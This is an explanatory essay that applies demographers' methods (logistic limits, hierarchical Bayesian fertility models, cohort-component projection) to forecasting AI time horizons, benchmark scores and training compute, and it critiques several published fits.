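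The limit on *z* also rules out a lasting acceleration. Nothing in 170 years of data suggested one, but a treatment that slowed ageing could produce larger gains than the model allows, apart from random errors. This restriction matters much more for AI. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 had set a speed limit for time horizons by the same rule. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240), or 1.76 doublings a year. If the errors in that rate are roughly normal, the upper end of a 99.9% interval is about 2.5 doublings a year, or one every 4.8 months. METR now reports one every 3.6 months, so the limit would have failed in little more than a year.

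Six years of data on a new technology cannot support as firm a limit as 170 years of mortality records. Demographers had also watched dozens of countries move from low to high life expectancy, so they could see how the pace of change varies with the level. No AI series has completed a comparable transition. A wrong speed limit does less damage at first than a wrong ceiling. After one year, a projection with the 4.8-month limit would be too low by a factor of 1.8, whereas a projection with a ceiling could not rise at all once the series reached it.

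### A logistic curve for AI time horizons

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, already in the past. Kwa and colleagues had fitted a similar curve to earlier data and found an inflection point far in the future.

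Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, those figures correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison favors the logistic curve because it measures errors in the horizon itself, which is what Ge and colleagues minimized when they fitted that curve. METR instead minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Without the logarithm, the longest horizons dominate. In minutes, a tenfold error on GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds adds less than 0.1 to the sum of squares, while a 10 percent error on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds about 188.

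Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and call the comparison unfair. They also point out that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their models have more parameters than METR's. They say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

They do not state the curve's ceiling, but it must be twice the curve's value at the inflection on 6 June 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates from that summer: 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. (METR later raised its estimate for o3.) If the curve's value at the inflection was between these two estimates, its ceiling is between 3.1 and 3.7 hours.

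METR had already measured a longer horizon. It added Claude Opus 4.5 to its list on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives the model's horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes, about 40 percent above the implied ceiling. METR measured this before revising its task suite in January, so a change of tasks cannot explain the gap, although measurement error might.

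Results from later models make measurement error an unlikely explanation. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on the revised suite was about 12 hours, and the bottom of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, is still above the ceiling. The 27 hours METR reported in November came from a new, harder set of tasks, so the comparison with 2025 is rough. But dividing 27 hours by 2.3, the largest shift ErnestScribbler found from systematic errors in the human times, still gives about 12 hours.

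The pace of growth is independent evidence against the logistic curve. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls throughout, reaching half its early value at the inflection point, but measured doubling times got shorter. A single logistic curve cannot fit a lasting increase in the percentage growth rate, whatever its ceiling.

Another fit from the same month shows how little the data constrained the ceiling. On the personal blog *AGI Progress Journal*, akimakimov (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's data after METR had added Claude Opus 4.6 and got a ceiling of about 17 days, or about 400 hours (the blog counts 24 hours to the day). That is more than a hundred times the 3.4 hours that Ge and colleagues' curve implies. The two fits used different methods and versions of the data, but their ceilings are too far apart for anyone planning for the next few years to treat them as estimates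 of the same limit.

### Separate curves for base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues' second proposal is more interesting than the single curve. They suggest that two technologies drove progress, the base model and the training that lets it reason at length, and that each follows its own S-shape. The model multiplies them:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

Here *h* is the horizon of a model released on date *d*, *b* and *r* are logistic curves for base and reasoning ability, and the γ's are constants. For models without reasoning, *r* is zero. The fitted inflections are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, growth looked exponential because gains in reasoning took the place of slowing gains in base ability, and progress will plateau without another breakthrough of similar size.

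Ge and colleagues prove a simplified version of this. If capability is the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflections, it grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each technology matures, and flattens after the last. A product's percentage growth rate is the sum of its factors' growth rates, and every logistic factor's growth rate falls over time, so the simplified model's percentage growth rate can never rise. In the fitted model it can, because reasoning enters as 1 + γ₂*r*. Growth in *r* barely affects the total while *r* is tiny, but contributes more as *r* gets larger.

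This makes the two-curve model harder to dismiss than the single curve. The two-curve model also predicts that horizons will grow less than fourfold after June 2026, however long one waits. The reasoning curve reaches its inflection that month and can at most double from there, while the base curve, already past its own inflection, can rise by less than a factor of two. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would quadruple in a little over seven months. Measurements on a consistent set of tasks in 2027 should distinguish the two-curve model from continued growth at that rate.

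Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* independently supports treating reasoning models as a separate trend. It compares several ways of fitting four measures of capability. On three of them, a pair of straight lines fit best overall, with the reasoning models' line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. However, the straight lines contain no sign of the reasoning trend levelling off. Ge and colleagues get the plateau from the shape they chose for the reasoning curve, and they had only about a year of reasoning models to estimate it from.

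### Which AI quantities have a ceiling

A ceiling improves a forecast most when the forecaster knows it independently of the fitted curve. Benchmark scores are the clearest case, since no score can exceed 100 percent. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

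With the ceiling fixed at 100 percent, a logistic curve becomes a straight line in the log-odds of the score *p*:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bt$$

The log-odds rose from about −2.9 to 3.7 in 14 months, or 0.47 a month. If progress had been steady on this scale, the score would have initially risen by 2.3 percentage points a month. A straight line through the scores at that pace would have reached 37 percent by September 2026, and an exponential with the same initial growth rate would have reached about 2,800 percent. The bounded curve avoids both errors, but this calculation takes its slope from the final score, which nobody had in July 2025. A forecaster who knows the ceiling has the right shape but still has to estimate the speed. When models score near zero, there may be almost nothing to estimate it from, and Erdil (2025) warns in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extending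 a line from such scores can put success decades or centuries away.

Ability can also keep improving after a benchmark reaches its ceiling, because a saturated test can't measure further progress. This problem is harder to see in METR's time horizons, which have no maximum even though the task suite has a longest task. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the suite it used then. If a model solves nearly every task, the task length at which it would succeed 50% of the time lies beyond the longest task, so METR has to extrapolate the fitted curve to estimate it. The estimates then become erratic instead of flattening, and a forecaster watching for a plateau may not notice that the test can no longer measure progress reliably.

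Training compute has real limits in electricity, chips and money, but these limits move. A ceiling that itself grows at rate *g* changes the logistic equation to

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = r\,y\left(1-\frac{y}{K_0e^{gt}}\right)$$

If *g* is smaller than *r*, *y* eventually settles at a fixed share of the ceiling, 1 − *g*/*r*, and then grows at rate *g*. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs would grow fivefold a year without a limit, while the compute that companies can power and pay for doubles each year. The largest runs would eventually use 57 percent of the available compute and then double every year. Growth would slow but not stop, so a forecaster would do better to estimate how fast the limit grows than to look for a final ceiling. Forecasters can make that estimate from data on chip production and investment long before growth in training compute slows.

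Engineers can sometimes calculate a ceiling from the technology. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of airspeed records, which rose through several generations of engines until ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. An engineer could have worked out that limit, but predicting that the record would stand also required knowing that no government would pay for the next technology.

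Nobody has made a comparable calculation for AI capability in general. Epoch AI's capability index has no maximum, and human performance is not an obvious ceiling. Erdil uses the brain as proof of what is possible rather than as a limit. He puts its computing power at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a person's learning up to the age of 30 at about 10²⁴ operations, a total that frontier training runs have already exceeded. If those figures are roughly right, AI could at least match the brain with present computing power, provided someone finds good enough algorithms.

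The time horizon may stop being a useful scale before capability reaches any limit. Cotra points out that people can usually divide a month-long software project into shorter pieces, but that an hour of debugging is much harder to divide. An AI that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of almost any length by dividing them among copies of itself. Its time horizon would then rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a large project well is itself a long task.

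Without a known ceiling, a forecaster can still estimate when a trend might change. Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which a process that nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest form, the chance that a trend of age *t* ends within the next *s* years is

$$\frac{s}{t+s}$$

If the current era of AI began in 2019, the trend is seven years old and has a 22 percent chance of ending within two years under the rule. Dating the era from the first reasoning models in 2024 makes the trend about two years old and raises that chance to 50 percent. The rule also doesn't indicate whether the trend would slow down or speed up.

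## Learning one trend from many: hierarchical models

The fertility version of the UN's double logistic curve has five parameters, which determine how fast a country's fertility falls at each fertility level. To estimate them, demographers in 2010 had at most twelve five-year data points per country, and so at most eleven changes between points. Fewer of those changes were useful for countries whose decline started late. A curve with five parameters can closely fit eleven noisy changes and still forecast badly, and a country that has only begun its decline has no data on how the decline will end.

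UN analysts used to project each country's fertility, like its life expectancy, by picking a preset curve. The fertility curves were "slow-slow", "fast-slow" and "fast-fast". Alkema, Raftery and colleagues found in *Probabilistic Projections of the Total Fertility Rate for All Countries* (2011) that real declines varied more than these curves. At its fastest, fertility fell by about one child per woman every five years in Thailand, but by only about 0.4 in India. Mozambique's decline had so far been slower than the UN's curves implied.

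To allow for this variety, Alkema and colleagues used a hierarchical model that gives each country its own parameters. They assumed these parameters were draws from a "world" distribution, which they estimated from all the countries together. This is a compromise between fitting each country separately, which would give unstable estimates, and fitting one curve to all countries, which would give stable estimates but treat the difference between Thailand and India as noise.

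### The UN's fertility model

Alkema and colleagues divide a country's fertility history into three phases. In Phase I, fertility is high and has not started to fall. They leave this phase out because every country has now passed through it. Phase II is the decline. They date the start of Phase III from two successive five-year increases in fertility at a level below 2 children per woman. Twenty countries had reached Phase III by 2010.

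For Phase II, the model is

$$f_{c,t+1} = f_{c,t} - g(\theta_c, f_{c,t}) + \varepsilon_{c,t}$$

where *f* is the fertility rate of country *c* in period *t*, *g* is the expected drop according to the double logistic curve, and *ε* is a random error. The country's five parameters make up θ. Four of them mark out the levels of fertility at which the decline speeds up, runs at close to full speed, slows down and nearly stops. The fifth, *d*, is the largest drop the curve allows in five years.

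The next level of the model describes how these parameters vary between countries. Alkema and colleagues restrict *d* to between 0.25 and 2.5 children, because the fastest decline on record, in China, was about 2 children in five years. They then convert *d* to a scale without limits and give it a normal distribution:

$$d_c^* = \log\frac{d_c-0.25}{2.5-d_c}, \qquad d_c^* \sim N(\chi,\psi^2)$$

Here χ is the world average and ψ measures how much countries differ. The other parameters have similar distributions. The data largely determine χ and ψ, because their priors (the probability distributions set before seeing the data) are very spread out. The more alike countries' declines have been, the smaller the estimate of ψ, and the more each country's curve depends on the world pattern rather than its own data.

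The size of the random error also varies. Alkema and colleagues found that actual declines scattered most widely around the curve when fertility was between 4 and 5, and that the scatter shrank over time. *Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate* (Liu, Raftery and Ševčíková, 2022), which adapts the model to yearly data, gives a formula for the error's standard deviation. For years after 1975 it amounts to

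$$\sigma = \begin{cases} \sigma_0 - a\,(f-S) & \text{if } f > S \\ \sigma_0 - b\,(S-f) & \text{if } f < S \end{cases}$$

The standard deviation peaks at σ₀ when fertility equals *S* and declines linearly on either side. An extra factor rescales it for earlier years. A forecaster of benchmark scores would want the standard deviation to vary with the score in a similar way, because a score near 0 or 100 percent has less room to move than one near 50.

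Alkema and colleagues estimated all these quantities together using Markov chain Monte Carlo, an algorithm that moves through possible combinations of parameter values and visits the more probable ones, given the data and the priors, more often. They ran it for 100,000 steps and discarded the first 2,000. Each of the remaining 98,000 samples contains a world distribution and a complete curve for every country. The sampled curves are similar for a country with a long record of decline. They differ widely for Mozambique, where the fastest drop in each curve ranges from about 0.3 to 0.8 children per five years.

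A simulated future starts from one of these samples. The computer looks up the expected drop at the current fertility rate, adds a random error, and repeats the calculation from the new rate. Once the simulated rate has fallen far enough and turned upwards, the country enters Phase III, in which

$$f_{t+1} = \mu + \rho\,(f_t - \mu) + e_t$$

In the 2011 version, the long-run level μ was 2.1 for every country. The estimate of ρ was about 0.91, so the gap between a country's fertility and 2.1 shrinks by roughly 9 percent every five years, apart from random errors. The projection is the median of many futures simulated this way.

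Each simulated future keeps its own sampled curve throughout Phase II. If that curve is slow, fertility tends to fall slowly in every period, so errors about the pace accumulate instead of cancelling out. For 2045–2050, the 80% interval is 1.85 to 3.42 children for Mozambique and 1.52 to 2.02 for Italy. Adding and subtracting half a child would have given both countries a range one child wide, which is too narrow for Mozambique and too wide for Italy if the model is right.

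### How much weight to give a benchmark's own trend

Alkema and colleagues describe each country's estimates as weighted averages of the world pattern and the country's own data. An invented one-parameter AI example shows where the weights come from. Suppose researchers measure time horizons separately on several benchmarks. On a new benchmark, the estimated growth is 4.0 doublings a year, with a standard error of 1.0 because few models have taken the test. Across the group of benchmarks, the true growth rates have a mean of 2.5 doublings a year and a standard deviation of 0.5.

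Call the benchmark's own estimate *b* and its standard error *s*, and the group's mean *m* and its spread τ. If everything follows a normal distribution, the combined estimate is

$$\hat b = w\,b + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

and its standard deviation is τ√(1 − *w*). In the example, *w* is 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. The pooled slope is 0.2 × 4.0 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.8 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Statisticians call this pull towards the group average shrinkage, and it weakens as the benchmark's own data improve.

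| Standard error of the benchmark's own slope | Weight on its own data | Pooled slope (doublings a year) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.06 | 2.6 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 3.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 3.7 | 0.22 |

Pooling changes the forecast substantially. Based only on the new benchmark's own data, the horizon would grow 256-fold in two years, with an 80% interval from 43-fold to about 1,500-fold. With the pooled slope, it would grow 49-fold, with an interval from 22-fold to 107-fold. Both intervals cover only uncertainty about the slope and assume that the slope stays constant.

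Shrinkage improves forecasts on average because an extreme estimate from little data is often partly due to chance. It makes them worse when the extreme estimate is correct. If the new benchmark's true rate is 4.0, it lies well outside the pooled 80% interval for the slope, about 2.2 to 3.4. A forecaster who had ignored the other benchmarks would have done better.

The pooled slope also depends on τ, which has to be estimated. If τ were 1.0 instead of 0.5, the weight on the benchmark's own data would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 and the pooled slope from 2.8 to 3.25. Alkema and colleagues had 196 countries, enough to estimate a standard deviation like τ with a typical error of about 5 percent if they knew each country's parameters exactly. With ten benchmarks, the typical error would be about 24 percent, and errors in the individual slopes would make it larger. A full hierarchical model carries the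 uncertainty about *m* and τ into the forecast, whereas the simple formula treats both as known.

### AI methods that combine benchmarks

AI researchers face a version of the UN's problem when they fit a separate curve to each benchmark. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) collects scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. It fits a logistic curve, a straight line and a Gompertz curve (an S-shape that need not be symmetric) to the best score achieved by each date. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the logistic curve fit slightly better than the Gompertz curve and had a ceiling of 92 percent. The best score had passed that ceiling by late August 2026, reaching 94.6 percent. For HumanEval, a programming test, the best curve had a ceiling of 104 percent, which is impossible.

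That score comes from *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post from the research blog of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab. It builds on an approach that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed for measuring models and benchmarks on the same scale. Ho and colleagues assume that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\bigr)$$

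where *C* is the ability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope α is high if a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

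Ho and colleagues estimated these numbers from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible combinations, but the equation can compare two models with no tests in common if each shares some tests with a third model. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65, and the equation predicts WinoGrande scores of 83 and 93 percent. These scores are close together, so a harder test is needed to separate the best models.

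Unlike the UN, Ho and colleagues fitted their model by least squares, with a small penalty on large parameter values that works like a weak prior of fixed strength. A hierarchical model would instead estimate from the data how much benchmarks vary and set the prior's strength accordingly. The current ECI is closer to a hierarchical model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes it as combining Bayesian modelling, which attaches uncertainty to each estimate, with item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

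On Ho and colleagues' scale, the ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), and 0.55 units is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Extending the line gives a score of around 4.4 in October 2028. They call this extrapolation naive because, like METR's, it doesn't account for what drives the trend. They also note that a forecast made this way in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, would have been somewhat too low.

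Pooling therefore gives Ho and colleagues a better measure of ability, but their forecast is still a straight line through a single series. The UN model can use Thailand's completed fertility decline to estimate how Mozambique's might slow, but AI has only one frontier, so combining benchmarks cannot show how the growth of AI ability will change.

It can still help to forecast a particular benchmark. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares direct forecasts with two-step forecasts. In the two-step forecasts, a straight line first predicts a shared measure of ability, such as a model's rating from people who vote between pairs of chatbots. An S-shaped curve then converts that measure into a benchmark score. Because many other results inform the trend in ability, a new benchmark needs its own data only for the conversion.

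*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four abilities instead of one. They correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark weights the four differently, and its S-shaped curve starts at the score expected from random guessing. Four abilities fit the evidence better than one. Ho and colleagues had already noticed that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

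The extra detail makes the model hard to estimate. Only 6 percent of the table of scores is filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate ability on four axes. Without added assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. The model therefore includes a prior that nudges each new release in a family, such as Claude Opus, above the one before it, with a larger nudge after a longer gap. A second prior assumes that human experts do at least as well as skilled non-experts on every axis. With both priors, all ten runs produced the same axes, but four still placed the human groups differently.

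That disagreement affects the forecasts. In most runs, the best models overtake a committee of human experts at long practical tasks around mid-2027. In the other four, models will soon have passed every human group on that axis. The two solutions fit the existing scores equally well, so a forecaster would have to report both. The dates also assume that the recent growth rate on each axis, estimated over a year and a half, will continue. The priors share information about the models' abilities, but the forecast growth rate doesn't come from a group of comparable trends.

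*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) shows shrinkage-like behaviour in a simpler task, filling in missing scores. It hides most of a benchmark's scores, reveals 5, 10, 15 or 20 of them, and uses results from other benchmarks to predict the rest. The 80% intervals narrow as it reveals more scores. This can reduce the cost of testing, but predicting an existing model's scores is easier than predicting those of a model that nobody has built.

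None of these methods does quite what the UN model does. A closer equivalent would take benchmarks that models have already saturated, estimate how the S-shaped curves of progress varied from one benchmark to another, and use that distribution as the starting point for forecasting progress on a new benchmark. Whether this would improve forecasts depends on how closely the new benchmark resembles the old ones.

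### When countries are not alike

A hierarchical model assumes that its units are exchangeable, meaning that a forecaster who knew only their names would have no reason to expect one to behave differently from another. Raftery and colleagues stress that exchangeable countries are not independent. Thailand's decline is informative about Mozambique's, but the model gives it no special relevance to any particular country. Alkema and colleagues considered adding a regional level, so that a country's estimates would draw more on data from its neighbours, but decided against it because proximity was a poor guide to similarity. Mozambique's decline had started slowly, while neighbouring Zimbabwe's was fast.

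The assumption is reasonable for Phase II, since many countries have gone through a decline of the same general shape. Phase III was more contentious. Setting the long-run level at 2.1 everywhere treated all countries as identical in this respect, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. The demographers Basten, Coleman and Gu objected that the expected recovery was based largely on European experience and that nothing suggested it would happen in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong or Singapore.

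Raftery and colleagues did not fully accept the criticism, but they showed how to accommodate it by letting each country have its own μ and ρ, drawn from world distributions. The projections hardly changed for most countries, but Singapore's long-run level fell from 2.1 to 1.5. Raftery recalls in an interview, *Developing and implementing the UN's probabilistic population projections* (Alexander and Raftery, 2024), that the estimated world average was 1.85, the same level UN demographers had previously assumed for every country.

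Singapore's estimates could depart from the world average because Singapore had its own Phase III data. The other four economies had not yet entered Phase III, and *Probabilistic Projection of Subnational Total Fertility Rates* (2017) explains that such countries take the world's average values. The revised model could therefore correct a wrong assumption about Singapore but had no data to do the same for South Korea. In a hierarchical model, the group average has the most influence on the cases with the least data of their own.

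Projections for Puerto Rico illustrate the effect of changing the group of countries. Its fertility rate fell from 2.1 in 2000 to 0.9 in 2021. In *A Bayesian Projection of the Total Fertility Rate of Puerto Rico*, Rosario Santos, Mattei and Pericchi Guerra (2023) fitted the UN's model twice, once using all countries and once replacing the world distribution with one for 17 countries whose fertility was below 1.5.

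| Group | Median for 2050 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 1.14 | 0.76 to 1.67 |
| 17 low-fertility countries | 1.10 | 0.56 to 1.77 |

Using the smaller group barely changed the median but made the interval about a third wider, mainly by lowering the bottom end. Both medians are well below the 1.5 that the UN and the U.S. Census Bureau projected, probably mostly because Rosario Santos and colleagues replaced starting fertility estimates that they considered too high. Correcting those estimates seems to have affected the median more than the choice of group did.

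The choice of group did affect the interval. In projections starting from 2000, the all-country interval contained Puerto Rico's actual fertility only until 2014, while the low-fertility interval contained it for all twenty years. However, this test favors the smaller group. Puerto Rico's fertility was 2.1 in 2000, so a forecaster at the time would have had no obvious reason to group it with countries below 1.5. The right comparison group is much easier to find after seeing how the series turned out.

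### Are benchmarks exchangeable?

Benchmarks are a less natural group than countries. Researchers design them so that current models fail, AI companies may train their models to do well on particular ones, and testers stop using them once models do too well. Each of these choices can distort what a forecaster learns from the group.

The first scores on a new benchmark are usually close to zero, and Ho and colleagues suspect that this led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Retired benchmarks lack scores for newer models. In the four-axis model, the eight tests that most clearly define the older question-answering axis have no results for models released after mid-2024. Recent models' positions on that axis come from the prior, so the post leaves the axis out of the forecasts. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* calls the changing set of informative tests a "moving battery",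 and these changes make it harder to compare models over long periods.

Deliberate targeting should make some benchmarks rise faster than others, but forecasters who know about it can still overestimate its effect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that some forecasters expected fast gains on SWE-bench Verified because companies optimize their models for it. The best score was 72 percent when they made their forecasts. Their median forecast for the end of the year was 88 percent, and the result was 81 percent. This is only one benchmark, so it can't settle how much targeting matters.

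Scores on different benchmarks have risen at very different speeds. On the log-odds scale, the top scores on MMLU rose by about 0.5 a year between 2020 and 2024, while those on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose by about 5.7 a year between July 2025 and September 2026. Even when MMLU scores are adjusted for guessing, the FrontierMath scores rose roughly ten times as fast. In Ho and colleagues' equation, the log-odds of a score rise α times as fast as ability. If ability had grown at a constant 0.55 units a year, FrontierMath Tier 4 would need an α of about 10, compared with roughly 1 for MMLU. Faster growth in ability or changes to the FrontierMath problems may explain part of the gap, but either would also make MMLU a poor guide to the newer benchmark.

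A hierarchical model fitted to such a varied group would have a large τ. Its interval for a new benchmark would be very wide until the benchmark had useful data, and after that the model would give little weight to the group average. The wide interval would have accurately reflected how little anyone knew in July 2025, but a forecaster could not have used it to tell whether FrontierMath Tier 4 would last one year or ten.

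Forecasters can narrow the interval if they can explain some of the variation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) finds that a benchmark's age and the size of its test set are the features most consistently associated with saturation, while task format shows no strong effect. A model could let the group average depend on such features, comparing each benchmark mainly with others of the same kind. Age is less useful for this than the association suggests, because older benchmarks have had longer to saturate. A forecaster would need features that predict how quickly a benchmark saturates.

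Ševčíková, Raftery and Gerland (2018), in the published version of the 2017 paper on regional fertility, compared ways to project fertility in the regions of 47 countries. The best method multiplied each simulated national path by a regional factor that could change slowly over time, so each region followed its own country instead of being drawn separately from a world distribution. An AI forecaster could similarly simulate the growth of general ability once and let each benchmark's score depart from what that ability predicts. Letting that departure change over time would also allow for companies that start or stop training for a particular test.

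## Splitting a trend into its drivers and adding up their errors

UN demographers build a population projection from separate projections of fertility, mortality and migration. An AI forecaster can similarly split the growth of training compute into growth in spending, improvements in chips and changes in how companies use the chips. This helps when the forecaster knows something about one driver that is hard to see in the total, such as that the driver is about to reach a limit. But the forecaster then has to combine the errors of several forecasts, which is easy to do badly.

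### Following each age group

Raftery and colleagues write a simplified version of the cohort-component method, for women only, as

$$\mathbf{n}_{t+1} = \mathbf{P}_t\,\mathbf{n}_t + \mathbf{m}_t$$

Here **n** lists the number of women in each age group, **m** is net migration and the matrix **P** holds the period's birth and survival rates. Take two age groups, 0 to 24 and 25 to 49, and periods of 25 years. (Women over 50 can drop out of the example because they have no more children.) Suppose a country has 3 million women and girls in the younger group and 2 million in the older, nobody migrates, and nobody dies before 50. In each period the younger group has 0.8 daughters per woman and the older group 0.2, so each woman has one daughter over her life and exactly replaces herself. After 25 years the two groups are

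$$\begin{bmatrix}0.8 & 0.2\\ 1 & 0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}3\\ 2\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}2.8\\ 3.0\end{bmatrix}$$

The population under 50 has grown from 5.0 to 5.8 million and eventually settles at about 5.7 million. Demographers call this growth "population momentum". It occurs even if each woman has only one daughter, because a large young generation has yet to have children.

The same example shows how slowly a mistake about fertility spreads. Suppose birth rates turn out 20 percent lower than the forecaster assumed.

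| Age group | Error after 25 years | Error after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 24 | −20% | −33% |
| 25 to 49 | 0% | −20% |
| Both | −10% | −26% |

After 25 years the forecast for the older group is exactly right, because all of those women were alive at the start. After 50 years the forecasts for both groups are wrong, and the error in the younger group has grown because there are fewer mothers as well as fewer daughters per mother. This is why the method works well for about two decades. When Raftery and colleagues fitted their model to data up to 1990, its projections of 159 countries' populations over the next 20 years were reasonably accurate.

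### Chips already on order

Chips already in use are a weaker basis for a forecast than people already born, because newer chips soon provide most of the computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continues, today's chips will provide only about 30 percent of capacity in one year and 9 percent in two, even if none are retired. Chips last for several years, but their share of capacity shrinks as newer ones are added. Epoch AI found that, at recent growth rates, about four years after a generation of Nvidia chips is introduced, that generation and earlier ones together provide less than half of the total capacity of Nvidia chips.

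A closer counterpart is the chips and buildings that companies have ordered but not yet received. How far ahead these allow a forecaster to see depends on how long they take to deliver. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated these lead times for a single AI company:

| What the company must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
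| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. It expected this to slow investment, because investors want to see the returns on one step before paying for a much larger one. It estimated that a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. There is no sign of this slowdown yet at OpenAI, where spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year at the time of the estimate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth at threefold in November 2026. Longer lead times would, however, let forecasters see further ahead.

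Forecasters can currently see planned data centres about two years ahead. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. In June 2026, Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company announcements to list the sites that could become the world's largest data centre. It measured each site's computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. The capacity of the largest data centre had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, and extending that trend gives about 2.9 million H100 equivalents in mid-2027. The list gives only 1.1 million, because Epoch AI found nothing meaningfully larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 due before the second half of that year. The list also includes two much larger sites, with 3.5 and 3.7 million, which should bring the largest capacity back near the trend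 by January 2028.

The trend line alone doesn't show this plateau, which a forecaster without the trend line might mistake for the end of the trend. In November 2026 Colossus 2 was still the largest site, as expected from the list. Epoch AI thinks its capacity figures for record-holding sites are within a factor of 1.3, and its dates within three months, about 80 percent of the time. Its figures for future sites are less certain, and delays are more likely than early openings.

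The list probably covers the largest sites only until 2028. Beyond that, forecasters have to predict decisions that companies haven't made, and the range of their forecast becomes very wide. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that between 20 million and 400 million H100 equivalents could be available for training in 2030. Two years of visibility is still useful, but demographers have about twenty.

### Spending, price and share

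A forecaster can write the compute used to train a company's largest model as

$$C = M \times q \times s$$

where *M* is the company's yearly spending on compute, *q* is the number of operations each dollar buys and *s* is the share of those operations that go into one training run. A company that spends $10 billion, gets 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar and uses a tenth of them for one run can train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. This is about Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. The growth factors multiply too. If spending grows 2.5-fold in a year while operations per dollar and the share each grow 1.4-fold, training compute grows 4.9-fold.

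The split is useful because *s* can't exceed 100 percent. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training compute grew 4.8-fold a year from 2020, and that longer training runs account for about a third of this. A longer run takes a larger share of a year's operations, but runs much longer than a year seem unlikely. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would fall to roughly threefold a year unless another driver grew faster, and a straight line fitted to total training compute would miss this slowdown.

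A company's share of the world's chips also has a limit. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic expanded their compute faster than the industry in 2025, and a company can do this for years if it starts small. But if a company had a tenth of the world's AI compute and grew its compute fourfold a year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, it would own all of it in about five years.

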